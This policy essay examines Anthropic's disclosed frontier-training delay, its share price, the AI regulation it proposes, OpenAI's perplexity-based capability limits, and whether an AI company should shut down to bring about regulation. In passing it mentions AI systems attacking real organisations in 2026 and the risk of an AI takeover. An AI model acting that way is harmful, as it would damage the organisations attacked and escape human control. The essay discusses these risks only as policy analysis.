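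Investors probably already knew about the delay. Anthropic disclosed in its 26 October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported this again on the day the shares began trading. Tech Trenches infers that the October and November disclosures concern the same delay, which seems likely because both involve one new model, a similar length of time and the protection of its weights. In October, however, Anthropic presented the delay as a business risk and gave only theft as the reason. It added alignment as a second reason after the listing.

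The earlier disclosure makes the delay more believable, because a company that lies in a prospectus can face lawsuits and penalties, while exaggerating in an essay is much less risky. So Anthropic very likely did postpone something.

People outside Anthropic cannot easily confirm the details, because they never saw the original schedule and will not see the new training run begin. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, who could in principle check both dates, and METR's weeks inside the company suggest that such access is practical. Anthropic could also resume early without telling anyone, since it alone decides when its security is good enough. Its employees would know, however, and the July letter suggests that some would be willing to say so.

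Better protection against theft also helps Anthropic commercially, since even a company with a harmless model would want to stop competitors from copying it. The security part of the delay is therefore weak evidence of danger, and the alignment part is somewhat better evidence. Amodei did not say how much of the six weeks went to each.

### A rise of 15.9% in one day

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45 on 30 November, whereas Merck's had fallen sharply when it withdrew Vioxx. A reader might conclude from this that Anthropic had given up nothing, or that investors had rewarded its caution.

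The share price rose too much for the delay to be a plausible cause. Before the listing, NDTV Profit valued the company at about $1.4 trillion if the shares sold for $78 each, which implies about 18 billion shares. A gain of $14.57 per share would therefore add roughly $260 billion to the company's value. Starting a training run six weeks late seems unlikely to be worth that much, especially if investors had known about the delay for a month.

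Investors had several other reasons to buy. The shares had slid the week before, and even after the rise they were below the roughly $111 at which they had first traded. The index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at the close that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption, though some experts doubted them. Nobody can separate these effects from one day's prices.

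The price suggests that investors did not expect the delay to seriously harm the company. If they had, they could have sold their shares but could not have ended the delay, because under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a trust with no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board.

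### Voluntary steps and the law Amodei wants

Amodei used the announcement to propose a federal law. He wanted companies to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and he wanted government agencies or licensed organisations to test models. His other proposals resemble what Anthropic says it already does.

| | What the law would require | What Anthropic does voluntarily |
| --- | --- | --- |
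| Evaluators inside the company | Access like an employee's | Has begun working with them |
| Wait before a new model helps to build the next | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days |
| Halts | An agency blocks models that pass a threshold without adequate safeguards | At least six weeks, until Anthropic is satisfied |

Anthropic's steps resemble the early compliance in Denicolò's model. If the company can keep competing with evaluators in its offices and a 14-day wait, officials have some evidence that other companies could too. But a 14-day wait is little evidence of how much a 90-day wait would set a company back. Tech Trenches also points out that Amodei named nobody to check whether Anthropic observes the 14-day wait. During the wait, Anthropic may still use the model for safety research, and it decides what counts as safety research.

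### OpenAI's statement on the same day

A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people could not understand it. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

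OpenAI suggested basing these thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations, so a lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI promised to publish its own perplexity figures.

Companies cannot directly compare these figures, because their models divide text into different pieces. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1 in 100. If the first model treats the word as one piece, its perplexity is 100. If the second splits the word into two pieces and gives each a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10, although it predicted the word no better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that laboratories calculate the measure differently. A regulator would need to choose the test text and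 the unit of text before using perplexity as a limit.

OpenAI set no numerical threshold or date and named no body to enforce the limits. It also said that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. That promise does not bind OpenAI to anything until somebody defines what surrendering control would look like. Publishing perplexity is a small step towards verifiable disclosure. The pause in September was a greater sacrifice than anything OpenAI announced in November.

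### The charge of self-interest

In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get rules that suited it. Tech Trenches makes a similar case about the November essay, arguing that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government tests and resident evaluators more easily than a smaller rival can. The post also shows that the company's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came close to product launches or fundraising, though its author admits he cannot prove anyone planned this. There were so many warnings, launches and funding rounds that year that some overlap was almost unavoidable.

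Critics gained better evidence in October, when Politico reported on a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said this would displace parts of SB 53, a Californian law that Anthropic had endorsed the year before. Within days a company official promised to revise the language on federal pre-emption. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that by 30 November Amodei wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling". The company may have changed its mind, or the leak may have made its first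 position too embarrassing to keep.

Amodei has answered the general charge by saying that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The economist Alex Tabarrok has offered a different defence, arguing that companies that capture regulators usually do it slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly and mostly distrust the industry.

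The waiting period is also an odd choice for a company that only wants to burden its rivals. It would apply to the developers of the most advanced models, so Anthropic would be among the first affected. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to competitors if that plan fails. A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow the plan.

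Self-interest better explains Amodei's support for three chip-export bills, which OpenAI also backs. The bills would limit what Chinese competitors can buy and would cost Anthropic little or nothing. Congress may still have good reasons to pass them, just as the FDA had good reason to restrict the original OxyContin.

Some critics think Anthropic is reckless rather than too eager for regulation. Several safety researchers have broken with the company, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. These critics thought a six-week delay did not make up for the company's work on AI that improves itself.

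### Laws in force and bills before Congress

Work on the main safety laws that already applied to frontier developers began before the warnings and break-ins of 2026. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and legislators later added duties for companies that make general-purpose models. Those duties began to apply in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine such companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model off the European market. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Anthropic's endorsement may have helped SB 53 pass, but the company had not halted any sales or training to secure its passage.

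In early December 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on the safety of frontier models. AP describes several bills and drafts, some bipartisan, that would set safety standards, require continuous independent evaluation or make companies report incidents. Some legislators want developers to keep a working "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. There was no agreement on which proposals to enact, or on whether a federal law should override state ones.

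The bills' details suggest what influenced them. Incident reporting and kill switches are natural responses to the summer's break-ins. Independent evaluation is closer to what Amodei had requested, although outside groups had also asked for audits. The break-ins probably did more than the warnings to create demand for a law. Companies had warned about extinction since 2023, but Congress had not passed one, and much of the pressure on legislators came after AI systems had attacked real organisations. But the models had also become more capable by then, which may explain some of that pressure.

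The midterm elections changed the prospects for a law more than the companies' warnings or pauses did. Democrats won control of Congress, and they are more interested in restricting AI than the Republicans who had led it for two years. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The poll followed a summer of break-ins and executives' warnings, and it cannot show which of these had worried people.

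The chip bills had the best chance of becoming law before the end of the year, because legislators were negotiating to attach them to defence legislation that Congress had to pass. The bills gained momentum from a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman whom American officials suspected of spying for China, while AI companies' fears about their own models contributed little.

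Broader safety bills will take longer, and any that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Trump could veto those that do pass, and AP reports that he has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Anthropic plans to begin its postponed pretraining in January, the month the new Congress meets.

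## Whether an AI company should shut down to bring about regulation

Anthropic's delay was far milder than the permanent shutdown that Dickens had proposed in June. He did not mind which frontier developer shut down. He saw almost no chance that any of them would, but thought it worth saying publicly that one should.

Others had considered the idea before. In January 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer included "self-destruction" among the possible outcomes for a responsible developer. Anthropic had come near the idea in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), though it did not promise to shut down. The company said that in a "pessimistic scenario", where making advanced AI safe is essentially impossible, its role would be to gather evidence of this and "to sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In a slightly less hopeless case,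 the company might help to halt AI progress while research continued.

### The argument for closing

Dickens's argument begins with a company that believes that its product may kill everyone and that nobody knows how to make it safe. Some people inside the industry seem sincerely afraid. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was right, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). But Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, so he could not honestly make the announcement Dickens wants unless he changed his mind.

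The next premise, that closing would convince governments when words have not, relies on the costly signal again. It is the best-supported part of the argument, at least for a company that is doing well.

Dickens also expects a closure to influence other developers. He counts at least three that have said they might prefer to slow down but fear that their rivals would carry on recklessly. If one of them stopped, the rest would have some evidence that coordination was possible. But they might instead see the closure as a business opportunity. One of his readers imagined a rival's chief executive telling investors the next day that AI had become so powerful that a competitor had shut down out of fear, and that his own company had a new technique for handling it.

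The last premise is that the alternative to a shutdown is worse. Dickens argues only that a shutdown has a better chance than racing ahead with "a dash of safety research on the side". He asks why companies would be able to slow down later if competition prevents them from doing so now.

Instead of closing or racing quietly, a company can keep operating and campaign for binding rules. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks including biological weapons and loss of control (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Dickens's case therefore depends on how much more a shutdown would achieve than a campaign like this.

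### An invented pause

A fictional news report set in the spring of 2026 describes what might happen if Anthropic stopped training new models indefinitely but kept selling its existing ones. Everything it reports about the pause is invented, including the quotations attributed to real people. In the story, AI-related shares lose more than $800 billion in two days. A bill to halt data centre construction gains eight sponsors in Congress, and five governments call for emergency talks on a binding agreement. OpenAI offers jobs to Anthropic's staff, and a business professor calls the pause a scheme to bury competitors in compliance work.

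The story makes the argument's assumptions easier to see, but it isn't evidence about how governments would behave. In the story, officials believe the company at once and feel they have to respond, which are the first two of the five steps from a warning to a useful rule. By the end, nobody has passed a law, bound the other developers or made AI safer. Congress took three years to act after Merck withdrew Vioxx, and if AI legislation took as long, the other developers could train several more generations of models in the meantime.

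### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy seemed to commit it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) presents this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

The pledge had always contained an exception, though many people understood it as unconditional. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened the exception in the second version. If a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, and would then press the American government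 to regulate.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. In it, the company argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

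When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its plan for persuading governments had not worked well. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would help convince other companies and officials to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Meanwhile, the political climate had turned against regulation.

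Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead, but that promise lasts only as long as the lead, and leads among American developers are usually short. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic will match them. It makes no such promise for a close race against a less careful rival, which is when Dickens thinks stopping matters most. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

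In June the company said that it could not manage the problem alone and, according to the blog Tech Trenches, offered to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

Anthropic's worry about rivals is reasonable, since Amvac's takeover of DBCP shows how a less cautious company can benefit when others stop. But Anthropic assumes that a shutdown wouldn't change how rivals and governments behave, while Dickens thinks it could. Williams and Freund partly agree with him. They think a pause would have been a credible signal and might have prompted action on the problem of competition, though they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused.

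They also think it was better to drop the pledge openly than to keep one the company would not honour. The old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have forced an expensive halt. However, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some stopped believing any developer's safety promises. As a result, if Anthropic one day announces that AI is too dangerous to build, it may have to give up more to be believed.

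### Who would decide that AI cannot be built safely

When Amodei announced the training delay in November, he gave three reasons for continuing: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. He added, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would find out it was wrong, or why it would then stop. He would also like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined, which would show whether Amodei opposes any pause or only a unilateral one.

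As things stand, people inside Anthropic would decide whether to shut it down. A senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves decisions to develop or release models on the basis of risk assessments. The board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the trust that elects most of the board. The trust's members are probably the best placed to call a halt because they have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they depend heavily on what the company tells them.

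Anthropic warned in 2023 that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, and that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. A company that waits until it is convinced of the danger could therefore stop too late, as DuPont did when it waited for measured ozone loss.

In the same document, Anthropic concluded that it should always act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had enough evidence that it was not. Amodei's promise reverses the burden of proof, because Anthropic will now continue unless it is convinced that safety is impossible. The two positions lead to opposite decisions when the evidence is ambiguous, and the company says most of its evidence is.

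Anthropic could make a promise to stop training more credible by naming outsiders to decide when it must stop. They would not need a precise danger threshold, which the company has found hard to write. Anthropic already recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" that their most capable systems will not cause a catastrophe. It could promise to stop if a named panel with full access to its evidence found its own argument too weak.

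### Five objections to a shutdown

People might take the closure as an excuse for losing the race. This would be a serious problem for a developer with falling sales, but less so for Anthropic, whose products sell well. Which company closes therefore matters more than Dickens acknowledges. People might still think a leading company was deluded, and it would need to publish evidence to answer that suspicion.

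Rivals would also try to hire the staff, and a company in California could do little to prevent it, because the state does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Researchers can be quick to move. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board said it had dismissed him because he had not been candid with it, though some people remember the episode as a failed attempt to close OpenAI.

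Some staff would refuse to join rivals, especially those who had joined the company because of their fears about AI. If enough leading researchers left the field, progress might slow a little even without a law. But rivals could also take over the closed company's computing power. To prevent this, the company would have to keep paying for data centres it no longer used for training.

Another worry is that the American government would seize the models and continue the work itself, but it would need a legal basis. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills without authority from Congress, even though the country was at war in Korea. Congress could grant that authority, but the government would have to compensate the owners. The government also could not force the researchers to keep working, and it might struggle to build an equally good team.

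The company could destroy its models before announcing the closure, but it would then lose the systems that safety researchers most need to study. The government has already shown that it is willing to control frontier models. Fortune reports that, besides restricting Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026, officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Officials might respond to a shutdown by regulating the other developers, or decide that the technology is too valuable to leave unused.

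Shutting down would also set back the company's safety research. In 2023 Anthropic argued that some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that compelling evidence of danger would probably have to come from such models. Dickens answers that much useful research does not need the newest systems, and that researchers could study existing models and arrange with other developers to use newer ones. He also thinks the companies' research is doing little to prevent an AI takeover, so not much would be lost.

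A company that gave up development could still keep its safety staff. A tenth of Anthropic's $131 billion would pay 1,000 researchers $1 million a year each for 13 years, if creditors and investors did not get the money first. Getting access to rivals' latest models would be harder, because a rival might not want to show them to people who had just called the whole industry reckless.

The remaining objection is that shareholders could block the decision. Dickens believed Anthropic could legally close because it is a public benefit corporation, which has a stated social purpose as well as a duty to its investors. He was less sure about OpenAI, but he thought the fear of a lawsuit was a terrible reason for either company to risk everyone's lives.

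Delaware law mostly supports him on Anthropic. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the business affects and the public benefit named in its charter. If the directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, a court will accept the balance they strike unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. In a listed company, shareholders with as little as $2 million of stock between them can sue over that balance. That was fewer than 19,000 shares at Anthropic's closing price on 30 November, so somebody would almost certainly sue, but winning would be difficult.

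Formally dissolving the company would also require approval from holders of a majority of the voting shares. Anthropic's co-founders hold a narrow majority of the votes, so they could probably carry the decision if they agreed. Stopping a training run normally needs no shareholder vote. A company listed on a stock exchange must tell investors promptly about a material closure, but being listed does not create a duty to keep developing a product.

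OpenAI's operating company has also been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, and a nonprofit foundation appoints its board. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is an ordinary corporation. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled that the directors of such a company may not openly pursue a social goal at the expense of its value to shareholders. Alphabet's directors could still close a division if they reasonably thought its risks threatened the company. The decision would be harder to defend if they said they had made it only for humanity's sake.

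### How likely regulation would have to be

The case for a shutdown depends on how the risks of closing compare with those of staying open. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% if the company stays open and no effective regulation follows. Regulation would cut it to 6%. If the company closes and no regulation follows, the risk rises to 11%, because less careful developers take its place.

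Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of regulation if the company stays open. The overall risk is then 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.6%. If a shutdown brings regulation with probability *p*, the overall risk is 6% × *p* + 11% × (1 − *p*), or 11% − 5% × *p*. This is lower than 9.6% only if *p* is greater than 28%, so the shutdown has to make regulation nearly three times as likely.

The threshold changes considerably when one number changes and the others stay the same:

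| Assumption | Shutdown must give a chance of regulation above |
| --- | --- |
| Original example | 28% |
| No chance of regulation if the company stays open | 20% |
| 20% chance of regulation if it stays open | 36% |
| Regulation cuts the risk to 4% | 23% |
| Regulation cuts the risk only to 8% | 40% |
| Failed shutdown leaves the risk at 10% | 10% |
| Failed shutdown raises the risk to 12% | 40% |
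| Risk is 9% if the company stays open without regulation | 46% |
| Risk is 10.5% if it stays open without regulation | 19% |

Doubling all three risks, to 20%, 12% and 22%, leaves the threshold at 28%. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still agree about a shutdown if they agree on how much regulation would help and how much a failed shutdown would hurt.

The most important disagreement between Dickens and Anthropic is probably about what a shutdown would do if it failed to bring about regulation. Anthropic thinks the world would be less safe if a careful developer stopped and the others did not. Dickens thinks Anthropic's safety research does little good and that removing one competitor might slow the race. If closing alone reduced the risk from 10% to 9.5%, the company should close even if it had no hope of regulation.

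In the original example, the company should shut down only if the chance that this would lead to regulation is fairly high. The earlier illustration gave each of the five steps a four in five chance, for an overall chance of 33%, just above the threshold. If each step has a three in four chance, the overall chance is only 24%, and the company should stay open. Nobody can estimate the chance of each step accurately enough to tell these two cases apart.

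A change in politics can make a shutdown more promising without making it better than staying open. If the new Congress raised the chance of regulation to 30% even with the company open, a shutdown would have to raise it above 44% to be the better choice. The example also leaves out the option of waiting. A company that stays open can still close later, when the evidence is clearer or Congress is more willing to act, whereas a shutdown is hard to reverse. Waiting is valuable only if the company would actually close when its conditions for closing were met, so Dickens asks defenders of waiting to say what those conditions are.

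### Stopping less than everything

A developer could stop training more capable models and keep selling the ones it has. It would keep its income, its safety staff and many of its customers, at least until rivals' models became much better. It would lose little at first and more over time, so officials might not take the halt seriously for several months. Outsiders would also struggle to confirm that training had stopped.

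Even so, such a halt could be better than closing if it did less damage when it failed. Suppose the halt had a 25% chance of leading to regulation, compared with 30% for a complete shutdown, but the risk was 10.5% after a failed halt and 11% after a failed shutdown. The overall risk would then be about 9.4% with the halt and 9.5% with the shutdown.

A company could also publish its evidence without stopping anything. Anthropic now issues reports on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund value these reports, but doubt that a report would have the same effect as a pause if the company judged the risk unacceptable in it and still defended the model's release. The company also chooses most of what it discloses, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

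Publishing the evidence is still worth trying first, because the company can do so without giving rivals the market. If better evidence raised the chance of regulation from 10% to 20% while the company stayed open, the overall risk in the example would fall from 9.6% to 9.2%. A shutdown would then have to raise the chance of regulation above 36% to reduce the risk further. The evidence would be most useful if other laboratories could repeat the tests on other companies' models. Some details would have to stay secret, since a convincing demonstration that a model can help make a biological weapon could itself be dangerous.

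In a coordinated pause, several developers stop together, which removes most of the problem of rivals taking over. In a version that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If one model failed, its developer would pause and notify the others, who would pause similar work. They would resume once they had dealt with the danger. Each developer would give up much less than it would by stopping alone, but they would all need to trust the tests and be able to check that the others had stopped.

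American competition law is another obstacle, because it generally bars rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. A safety purpose might help their defence, but cautious lawyers would want the government to authorise the arrangement first. The practical tools are missing too, as the employees who signed the July letter pointed out.

Those tools could begin with rules in one country. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability, and suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good. This would bind American rivals to the same schedule, but developers elsewhere could continue. Proposed international agreements would therefore limit the computing power used in training and track the specialised chips that supply it, so that countries could check each other's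 compliance without relying on the companies' word.
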